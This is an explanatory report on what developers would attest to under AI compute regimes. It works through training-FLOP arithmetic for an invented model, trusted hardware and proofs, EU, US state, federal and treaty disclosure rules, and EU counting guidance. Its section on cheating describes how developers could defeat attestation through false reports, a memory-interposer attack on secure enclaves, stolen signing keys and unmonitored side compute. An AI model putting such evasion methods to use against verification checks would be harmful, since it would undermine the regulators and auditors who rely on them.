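# What an AI compute regime would attest to: training compute, architecture class, red-team results and deployment limits

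## What an attestation is and why compute regimes would use one

A compute regime is a law, an international agreement or a voluntary scheme that uses the amount of computing power behind an AI model to decide whether it needs oversight. Regulators need facts about each model that the developer usually holds. An attestation is a signed statement that a named model has a stated property, together with evidence that somebody else can check. Proposals most often ask developers to attest to four properties: how much computation went into training the model, what kind of model it is, what happened when testers tried to make it cause harm, and where and for what purposes people may use it.

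### Training, inference and FLOP

Today's language models are neural networks, which pass data through many layers of simple arithmetic. A network's parameters, most of which are also called weights, are the numbers it learns that determine its outputs. Text goes in and comes out as tokens, which are chunks about the size of a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the parameters. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) divides training into pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and post-training, which refines the result with less computation. Inference is running the trained model to produce outputs.

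Model M, an invented example to illustrate the arithmetic, is a dense transformer with 200 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. A transformer is the network design behind most leading models, and "dense" means that every token passes through all the parameters.

One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. Inference costs about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Training also requires a backward pass through the network to work out how each parameter should change, and this brings the cost to roughly three times that of inference, according to *A Multi-Agent Framework for Stateful Inference-Time Search* (2025). The result is 6 FLOP per parameter per token, a rule of thumb that *Inverse Scaling* (2023) calls the 6ND method, with N for parameters and D for training tokens. For Model M:

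6 × (200 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

By the 2-FLOP rule, processing 1,000 tokens at inference costs about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, tens of billions of times less.

FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second. A data centre with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, would finish Model M's training in about 21 days at full speed. At 40 per cent of full speed it would need 52 days, but the total would still be 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021) notes that many papers confuse the two quantities, using "FLOPS", the usual abbreviation for the speed, when they mean a total.

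### Why regulators look to compute

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that computing power is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. Large-scale training is detectable because a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts even before cooling. Chips are excludable because whoever holds them can refuse access to others, whereas anyone who has downloaded a dataset or an algorithm can copy it at almost no cost. Hardware is also quantifiable, since inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. Finally, supply is concentrated, since one company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and depends on lithography machines that only ASML builds.

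The same paper acknowledges that somebody could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, although nobody had demonstrated this for an AI supercomputer. It also acknowledges that finding the building does not reveal which models are inside, and that some narrow models may be dangerous despite needing little compute.

"Quantifiable" also covers two different measurements. Counting the chips in a data centre gives a ceiling on what its owner could have trained there. It doesn't show how much compute went into a particular model, so the regulator has to get that figure from the developer. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that measures of the compute used for a particular model were not fully standardised.

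Governments have mostly relied on developers' own reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the EU, the US and the UK and found that all three relied on self-reported compute and none had an independent technical way to check it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* argues that self-reporting cannot replace outside verification.

Developers and governments have reasons to resist the obvious remedy of giving inspectors full access. Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that companies fear losing their technical advantage to competitors, and states fear that rivals will find weaknesses to exploit. A compute regime therefore has a use for statements that outsiders can check without seeing the weights, training data or code.

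### The parts of an attestation

Computer security already has terms for attestation. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the roles for cases such as deciding whether to let a laptop join a company network. A *claim* is a piece of asserted information, often a name paired with a value. The *attester* produces *evidence*, a set of claims, which the *verifier* appraises before issuing a result. The *relying party* uses that result to make a decision.

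Attestation can be compared to getting and using a passport. A citizen (the attester) sends a birth certificate (the evidence) to a passport agency (the verifier), and the border officer (the relying party) accepts the passport without seeing the birth certificate.

For an AI model, it also helps to name the *subject*, the exact set of weights the claim is about. Suppose a developer claims that Model M took 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The developer is the attester, its training logs and chip-rental bills are the evidence, an audit firm could be the verifier, and a regulator could be the relying party. Relying parties apply their own rules to the result. Given the same evidence, a regulator with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure in the EU's AI Act, would impose extra duties on Model M, but one with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would not.

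Attestation still requires trust. A verifier that appraises evidence from a chip has to trust the chip's manufacturer, just as a border officer has to trust the passport agency.

Model M's record begins with four blank fields:

| Field | What the developer would state | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Total FLOP, and the rule for counting them | |
| Architecture class | The kind of model, and its inputs and outputs | |
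| Red-team results | Which harms testers tried to elicit, how, and what happened | |
| Deployment constraints | Where, by whom and for what people may use the model | |

The 1.8 × 10²⁵ from the rule of thumb cannot go in the top row as is, because it leaves out post-training and any failed or experimental runs, and nobody has yet said whether those count.

### Hashes, signatures, trusted hardware and proofs

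A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. If anyone changes a single weight in Model M's file, the hash changes too, so a record that includes the hash identifies that exact version of the file.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys, one that the signer keeps secret and one that the signer publishes. Anyone with the public key can confirm that a file was signed with the secret key and has not been altered since. A valid signature shows who vouches for a statement, but the statement may still be false.

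A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is an isolated part of a processor. The hardware encrypts the TEE's memory so that the machine's operator cannot read it, detects tampering with that memory, and signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch (Asad and Grunseid, 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*). A remote party can compare that measurement with the hash of the code it expected. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, measured a slowdown of about 1 to 3 per cent for well-configured inference and 10 to 13 per cent for training. They assumed the machine was secure. They also used only one machine, with eight chips, and did not measure traffic between machines, so the training figure may not hold for a model like M, which would need thousands of chips.

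A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, a developer could prove facts about Model M without showing anyone its weights. At present, proving a whole training run this way takes far too much computation. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that took about 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image-recognition network.

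In their own method, the developer first commits to the finished weights, the auditor then picks test texts, and the developer proves what score the committed weights achieve on them. Because the weights are fixed before the texts are known, the developer cannot tune the model to the test. For the operations they benchmarked, proving took 131 seconds on a model with 13 billion parameters, about a fifteenth of Model M's size. A proof of this kind could support an entry about test results, but it does not cover the training run, so it gives no count of the FLOP spent on training.

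### Three strengths of attestation, and how to cheat each

**A company's statement, backed by legal penalties,** can be defeated if the company writes down a false number and keeps anyone who knows better from speaking up. Model M's developer could report 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the estimate and just under the EU threshold, and would need to forge logs only if somebody asked for them. The penalty deters the company only to the extent that it expects someone to find out, which is one reason the UN Scientific Advisory Board lists whistleblower protection among its routes to verification. Still, a signed false number gives a prosecutor definite evidence that would not exist if the company had reported nothing.

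**A statement checked by an auditor.** Here a company that cheats has to fool an outsider, and the difficulty depends on how much access the outsider has. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months testing one system and accept most of the company's claims without checking them, so a consistent set of false documents would probably go undetected. At the next level, they spend months inside the company and see samples of training logs and records of how it allocated its chips. To cheat, the company would have to falsify those records or keep the hidden training run out of the sample. Brundage and colleagues expect audits at both levels to be better at catching mistakes than fraud.

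Their third level adds years of continuous monitoring and the authority to examine anything, and should expose most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs. The fourth is meant to catch deliberate deception even by a well-resourced company or state. In January 2026 they judged that neither level was feasible yet, and suggested 2027 as a possible date if serious investment began soon.

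When a statement is signed by hardware or proved cryptographically, false paperwork is no longer enough to cheat. A cheater needs a valid signature or proof for a false statement, or a way to do the forbidden work somewhere the check does not cover.

One route is to attack the chip. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail, in which an attacker who has also compromised the operating system places a small, cheap device between a memory chip and its slot. The attack takes about three minutes and defeats the latest protections from all three chipmakers. It is hard to reconcile with a claim, repeated in RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, by Vaultody, a company that safeguards digital assets, that such hardware is tamper-proof against physical access. A developer that owns its data centre has unrestricted physical access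 to the hardware. Stealing a signing key is worse, because *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains that whoever holds the key can in principle sign reports about software that never ran. Even careful designs have to assume that some hardware is trustworthy. *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting to the properties of large models, trusts the Intel processor and the Nvidia chip but treats whoever controls the host machine as an adversary.

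A cheat can also evade attestation without attacking the chip. A TEE attests only to the software inside it, so the same machine can run a second, unmonitored program alongside. Gloria Z considers a data centre of 10,000 chips in which 99 per cent of the capacity does approved and attested work. The remaining 1 per cent could accumulate 10²⁴ FLOP in under four months. A cheat can also look for settings that change how the software behaves but aren't included in the signed measurement. Breaking the mathematics of a zero-knowledge proof is probably the least promising option. It would be easier to prove something true about one model and deploy another, unless somebody compares the hashes.

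A hardware signature is harder to forge than a company's statement, but it covers only what the chip ran. An auditor with enough access can also ask about undeclared training runs. Hardware checks can already be used for ordinary commercial purposes. Harack describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and the developer Anthropic inspected shared code and ran it on private data from more than one organisation. He thinks current hardware is probably good enough for commercial models, but he would not rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China.

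### A correct number and a dangerous model

If every check works and the top row of Model M's record holds a correct, signed figure, the regulator knows how many operations went into training under the stated counting rule. Finding out what the model can do requires separate testing. More compute tends to improve a model's performance on its training objective, but Sastry and colleagues warn that this trend does not reliably predict performance on particular tasks, which can improve suddenly.

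The same gap affects red-team results, although those come much closer to measuring harm. Bengio and colleagues call it the "evaluation gap", meaning that results on standard tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. A developer could prove that Model M refused 98 per cent of the dangerous requests on an auditor's list, but the list could still omit the requests that a skilled attacker would try.

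## What existing laws and treaty proposals ask developers to declare

Model M's developer would have to declare a training-compute figure to the European Union, but nothing to California, New York or Illinois, because the model's 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP is below the 10²⁶ at which those states' laws begin to apply. Four published treaty proposals set numerical limits. Two would have banned the training run, and the other two would have required a licence for it.

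Most regimes use training compute to decide which developers have duties, but far fewer ask developers to state how much they used. In the American states, a developer that concludes it is under the threshold files nothing, so the regulator has no figure to check.

### The European Union

The EU's 2024 AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The provider must keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The provider may argue that its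 model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds.

These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, which also cover how to count FLOP. The Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026 and can impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

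A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way of meeting the duties. Signatories with systemic-risk models send the AI Office a Safety and Security Framework, which explains how the company manages severe risks, and a Model Report on each model. The European Commission expects providers that haven't signed to explain how they intend to comply. Companies submit all of this through an online platform called EU SEND. The Commission says the platform protects the confidentiality, integrity and authenticity of submissions, but, like a digital signature, it doesn't ensure that the figures in them are correct.

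### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws define a "frontier model", in almost the same words, as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. To reach that threshold, Model M would need further training that used about four and a half times the compute of its original training run. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to take past 10²⁶ operations. It becomes a "large frontier developer", with more duties, if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

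Only a handful of models exceed the threshold of 10²⁶ operations so far, according to a mid-2026 legal briefing on Mondaq, which cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

California's SB 53 came first and has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires every frontier developer to publish a "transparency report" on its website by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Large frontier developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, defined by the number of casualties or the amount of property damage. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

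The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The penalty clause applies only to *large* frontier developers. A start-up with $100 million in revenue that trained a model on 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have to publish a transparency report but would face no fine under this clause for failing to do so. New York's and Illinois's penalty clauses for missing reports have the same gap.

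Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original version used compute to decide which developers were large. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment replaced this with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

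The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires California's transparency report and adds a disclosure statement. Large developers must file the statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services before they may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and must renew it every two years. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, principal owners and contact people. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

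Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 in early July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), it largely follows the other two laws and carries the same penalties as New York's. Disclosure statements begin on 1 January 2027. The duties to publish a risk framework and undergo annual outside audits begin a year later. Neither of the other states requires these audits.

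Under all three laws, companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check what the companies say. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this division of labour in California. The laws' reporting lists don't include training compute, so companies don't have to disclose it. California may revisit this, because its Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer. Under SB 53, the department must consider whether parties other than the developer could verify who is covered.

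### Federal orders and bills in the United States

The 10²⁶ figure comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the state threshold mirrors the order's. The order required companies training models above that threshold to tell the Department of Commerce about planned and ongoing training, who held the model weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests. It set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

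His own order on frontier AI, of June 2026, set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. It gives no compute figure and, according to Mondaq, lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are covered. An official can respond to new evidence faster than a legislature can amend a number. But a developer planning a training run cannot tell from the order alone whether its model will qualify, whereas it could with the 10²⁶ threshold.

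On 29 September 2026, companies signed voluntary commitments with the president, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Until those standards are published, it is unclear whether the auditors will examine training compute.

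The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925, pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill text, published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), keeps the 10²⁶ threshold but sorts developers by spending as well as revenue. Over the preceding 36 months, a "large" developer had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The figures for a "very large" developer are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The lower tier would cover a heavily funded laboratory with few sales, which the states' $500 million revenue test would exclude.

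The bill would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise but not lower the compute threshold by regulation. Each violation of the reporting rules would carry a penalty of up to $1 million. Every day would count as a new violation, so the maximum for a report one month late would be around $30 million, compared with $1 million under California's law. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan, the Democrat working with Obernolte on the legislation, says the Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. It names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of a clause that would stop states from imposing their own rules on frontier transparency, auditing and incident reporting.

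The AI company Anthropic has circulated a competing draft, the AEGIS Act, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes as early and private. It builds on a framework Anthropic published in June 2026, whose rules would cover only developers of very large models with either annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual AI research spending above $1 billion. Covered developers would test their models for serious risks and publish reports on new models. Under this proposal, the government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington.

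Neither bill is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and thought a combined package could be ready for a floor vote in December. Unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and Democrats then take control of both houses. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the new majority as eager to act on AI but says it is still unclear what form its effort will take. For now, the state laws are the only binding American rules of this kind.

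### Treaty proposals: bans and licences

Proposals for international agreements use lower numbers, and some of the numbers are prohibitions. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight of them. Four concentrate on methods of verification and leave the threshold open. The other four set limits on total training compute:

- *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher and colleagues, would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³. Monitoring would start at 10²².
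- *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, would ban training above 10²⁵ and has no lower tier.
- *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Aguirre, would both ban training above 10²⁷ and require a licence from 10²⁵.

A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would be banned under one proposal, need a licence under two others and require notification under EU law. Model M used 18 times the compute that Scher and colleagues would allow. *A Narrow Path* would let Model M's developer apply for a licence, and would set the ban at 50 times the model's compute.

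Three of the four also limit hardware. Aguirre would require licenses for clusters starting at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and ban those above 10²⁰ FLOP/s, and Miotti and colleagues would set both limits ten times lower. Scher and colleagues would monitor clusters equivalent to 16 or more Nvidia H100 chips. An inspector can check these limits by counting chips, without asking what anyone trained on them.

How much regulators must rely on declarations depends on how the limits on total training compute and on cluster speed combine. A cluster running at Aguirre's licensing speed of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would accumulate 10²⁵ FLOP in about 116 days. A developer with a slightly slower, unlicensed cluster could therefore take about four months to train a model that needs a licence, and the authorities would depend on a declaration to find out. At the 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in *A Narrow Path*, the same total would take more than three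 years, so the speed limit would deter most developers. Sixteen H100s, at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, would pass the 10²² FLOP monitoring threshold in about a week but would need two years at full speed to reach Scher and colleagues' ban.

The treaty proposals would also collect different information than the laws do. Koopmanschap and Barten found that seven of the eight proposals include a registry of chip locations and five include reporting of compute use. Four would have an authority approve training before it starts. That authority would judge *planned* FLOP, so someone would have to compare the plan with the finished run. American state laws require a public report only at release, after training.

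### What each regime would put in the four fields

| Regime | From whom | Training compute | Architecture class | Test results | Use limits | When, and to whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of models above 10²³ FLOP, with more duties above 10²⁵ | A figure | Architecture, parameter count, inputs and outputs | Evaluations and red-teaming, above 10²⁵ only | Intended tasks and acceptable-use policy | To the AI Office: documentation on request, notification within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ |
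| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Developers above 10²⁶, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Nothing | Output types and languages | Summaries, from large developers only | Intended uses and general restrictions | To the public, by release |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developers above 10²⁶, with two higher tiers by revenue and spending | Nothing | Output types and languages | Risk assessments and their results | Intended uses and general restrictions | To the public, by release, with unredacted copies to the Department of Commerce |
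| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Companies training above 10²⁶ | Planned and ongoing training | Nothing | Red-team results | Nothing | To the Department of Commerce, on a continuing basis |
| Treaty proposals | Owners of large clusters and developers | Reports of compute use, in five of eight | Outside the comparison | Outside the comparison | Outside the comparison | Before or during training, to a national or international authority |

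**Training compute.** Of these jurisdictions, only the EU has a law in force that requires developers to declare training compute. An annex to the AI Act lists the contents of the technical documentation, which include the computational resources used in training ("e.g. number of floating point operations"), training time and energy consumption. Ansari's review of self-reported compute found that the provider supplies the compute figure.

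The American position is weaker, because developers count their compute privately and act on the result. All three states forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and forbid large developers from making them about compliance with their own frameworks. A company that wrongly concludes it has used 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP has made no statement, so these bans do not cover the error. The FRONTIER Act's ban is wider, covering every subject in the transparency report, but compute is not one of those subjects.

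New York could close this gap without new legislation. The disclosure statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and the office may also consider additional reporting requirements, so it could presumably add a line for total FLOP. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has nearly the same wording for its own statement. But only large developers that already accept they are above 10²⁶ FLOP would fill in the line. To catch a company that has miscounted or lied, a regulator would need filings from developers somewhat below the threshold. The EU gets these by starting its documentation duties at 10²³ FLOP.

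**Architecture class.** Under the same annex to the AI Act, providers must declare a model's architecture, its number of parameters, and the format of its inputs and outputs. They must also share most of this information with companies that build products on the model. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of this documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. A model's architecture doesn't determine whether the Act applies, so it is declared mainly for reference.

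The state laws don't require developers to declare a model's architecture class. A transparency report lists the languages a model supports and the kinds of output it produces, so Model M's report would list its output as "text". That entry would be the same if Model M were a mixture-of-experts model with ten times as many total parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters.

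In the three states, large frontier developers publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Smaller frontier developers publish none of this. The FRONTIER Act appears to require assessments from every frontier developer, but only assessments carried out under a risk framework, which only large developers need to have.

A company that provides a summary can choose how much detail to give. Illinois requires large developers to provide their summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". This would help a regulator compare reports if they all contained the same fields, but the Act doesn't specify the fields. Two machine-readable reports could therefore differ widely, with one company giving a success rate for each type of attack and another writing that its testers found no unacceptable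 risk.

Developers may also redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Under the state laws, the company keeps the unredacted version for five years, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require it to send a copy to the Under Secretary. A verifier would then have something to compare with the public report.

SB 53 has a larger omission for models that a company never releases. It defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so a company that keeps its most capable model for its own staff doesn't have to publish a transparency report on it. A large developer sends summaries of the risks from internal use to the Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential.

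**Use limits.** Developers describe these in their own words. California asks for the model's intended uses and "any generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on them, and New York and Illinois use the same phrase. Model M's developer could write that users must follow its usage policy, or it could list the countries, customers and purposes it excludes. Either would seem to satisfy the requirement. An outsider could test the list by trying to open an account from an excluded country, but the company can rewrite its usage policy after the report is published.

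The FRONTIER Act comes closest to treating a change in use limits as a change in the model. It defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in deployment that calls for a new risk assessment, such as releasing the weights or letting customers fine-tune the model. Either change would require a new transparency report from the developer, even if the weights stayed the same.

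## How training compute is defined and counted

The most detailed official instructions for counting training compute are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can authoritatively interpret the AI Act. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a provider that counts differently should expect to defend its method.

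The Commission reserves the right to revise the annex as technology changes, but it does not seem to have done so yet. On 1 May 2026, the official download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still offered the text of 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to April and July 2026, but these dates are probably mistakes because it describes the same 10²³ test. The 10²⁵ threshold had not changed either. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it but had not received a commitment.

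### What counts towards the total

The annex has two definitions of training compute. For the 10²³ FLOP test for general-purpose models, a provider counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For the 10²⁵ FLOP test for systemic risk, the provider counts "cumulative" compute, which is broader. Suppose a small model took 9 × 10²² FLOP to train, and its developer used another 2 × 10²² to generate training data. The model would presumably stay below the first threshold, because generating data doesn't update any parameters.

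The broader definition comes from recital 111 of the AI Act, an explanatory passage that covers activities meant to improve a model before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission thought a complete list was not feasible, so it wrote a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. It then gave examples of what counts and what doesn't.

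| Compute spent on | Counts towards 10²⁵? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that updates the parameters | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data (training data that a model produced), including samples the developer throws away | Yes |
| Training weights that the developer later merges into the model or uses as its starting point | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
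| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |
| Exploratory research, and failed experiments in generating data | No |
| Training a "teacher" model whose outputs another model learns to imitate (distillation) | No |
| Training reward models, which score another model's answers during training, and other auxiliary models | No |
| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | No |

Most of the exclusions follow from the general rule. Evaluations are excluded because they measure a model without changing it, and exploratory research is excluded because it improves the next model only through what the researchers learn. The rule also mostly settles whether Model M's failed and experimental runs count. If its developer tried three designs at small scale and then trained the full model using the best one, only the full run counts. An abandoned run would count if the developer reused its weights.

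Since red-teaming is exempt, testing a model more thoroughly cannot push it over the threshold. But the exemption covers only "purely diagnostic" work. If the developer later trains the model on the testers' transcripts, the compute used to produce them has contributed to the model and presumably counts.

Excluding teacher models and reward models is harder to reconcile with the general rule, because training a good teacher clearly contributes to what the student can do.

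### Synthetic data and merged weights

Suppose that 3 trillion of Model M's 15 trillion training tokens were synthetic, and that the developer generated them privately with another model of 200 billion parameters. Generating text is inference, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Ignoring the prompts that the generating model had to read, the cost is:

2 × (200 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

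This brings Model M's total to 1.92 × 10²⁵. The 6PD formula already includes the compute used for *training* on those tokens, since they are among the 15 trillion.

Discarded samples can add much more compute. In the annex's example, a developer generates 100 samples, trains on the best 10 and has to count the compute used to generate all 100. If Model M's developer had been equally selective, it would have generated 30 trillion tokens to get its 3 trillion. That would have taken 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, two-thirds as much as pre-training.

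If the same 3 trillion tokens came from a public dataset, the compute used to generate them would not count toward the total. The Commission excludes this compute because public synthetic data may be indistinguishable from other public data. On a literal reading, a developer slightly above the threshold could get below it by publishing its synthetic data.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study for the Commission, recommended not counting the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data. They argued that such data can serve many models, that auditors would struggle to identify it in a dataset or tell which model generated it, and that the rules should not treat companies differently for generating data rather than buying it. They acknowledged that recital 111 suggests counting this compute, and the Commission followed the recital.

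Practical objections still apply. A developer that buys private synthetic data, or generates it through another company's online service, may not know how large the generating model was or how many samples the seller discarded. It also can't log the hardware, which belongs to someone else.

Merging models raises a similar attribution problem. Suppose the developer makes two copies of Model M, trains each on a different subject with 10²⁴ FLOP, and averages their weights. Erben and colleagues would count the shared base once and each branch separately, for a total of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The annex includes the compute behind all the combined weights and doesn't mention shared bases, but it would be odd to count the same training run twice.

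The two approaches differ more if a developer combines ten separately trained models of 10²⁵ FLOP each into one mixture-of-experts model. The annex would count all ten, for a total of 10²⁶ FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest, because they argue that combining models mostly draws on capabilities the models already have. They admit that a developer could hide compute this way.

### The American definitions

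California, New York and Illinois have no equivalent of the annex. Their definition of a frontier model counts the compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications by the developer. It does not mention synthetic data, discarded samples or teacher models, and it sets no method of calculation or margin of error. A developer would have to decide for itself whether the 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP behind Model M's synthetic data was part of training.

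The state laws' wording is still clearer than that of Executive Order 14110. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, noted that the order left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted, so a developer could have trained a model to just below the threshold and improved it afterwards. They recommended counting fine-tuning once it exceeded 15 per cent of the original compute, because in the data they examined it began to make a statistically significant difference to performance at about that level. The state laws count all of the developer's own fine-tuning.

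### Counting from the architecture

The European Commission lets providers choose any method of estimation and describes two. The first is the 6-FLOP rule of thumb, which the annex writes as

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from three matrix multiplications.

1. In the forward pass, each parameter multiplies one incoming number, and the network adds the result to a running sum. That is one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP per parameter per token.
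2. The backward pass works out how a change in each layer's *inputs* would affect the error, so that it can pass this information to the layer before. This takes another multiplication of the same size, for 2 more FLOP.
3. The backward pass also works out how a change in each *parameter* would affect the error, so that training can adjust it. This takes 2 more.

The forward pass therefore takes 2PD FLOP and the backward pass 4PD. Updating the parameters adds almost nothing because it happens once per batch, which can contain millions of tokens. Normalisation and other small operations are also negligible. For Model M, the total of 6PD comes to 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

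D is the number of tokens the model processes, including repeats. In one of the annex's examples, a developer trained a model with 2.6 billion parameters on 61 billion tokens, repeated 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion and the total compute is about 1.5 × 10²³. The number of parameters alone isn't enough to tell whether a model is above the threshold for a general-purpose model. A model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens comes to 7.5 × 10²², which is below the threshold, while one with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens comes to 1.3 × 10²³, which is above it.

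The formula leaves out part of the attention mechanism, in which the model compares each token with earlier ones. The compute needed for these comparisons grows with the length of the text. According to the annex, the formula is safe when the number of parameters is much larger than one-twelfth of the number of tokens in the context, a condition that practically every language model meets. This appears to be a mistake. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the paper by Kaplan and colleagues that the annex cites, applies the condition to the model's *width*, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token.

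The correct condition is much stricter. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, attention increases training compute above 6PD by a fraction roughly equal to the context length divided by 12 times the width. If Model M had a width of 12,000, training on texts of 8,000 tokens would add about 6 per cent to 6PD, and training on texts of 131,000 tokens would add about 90 per cent.

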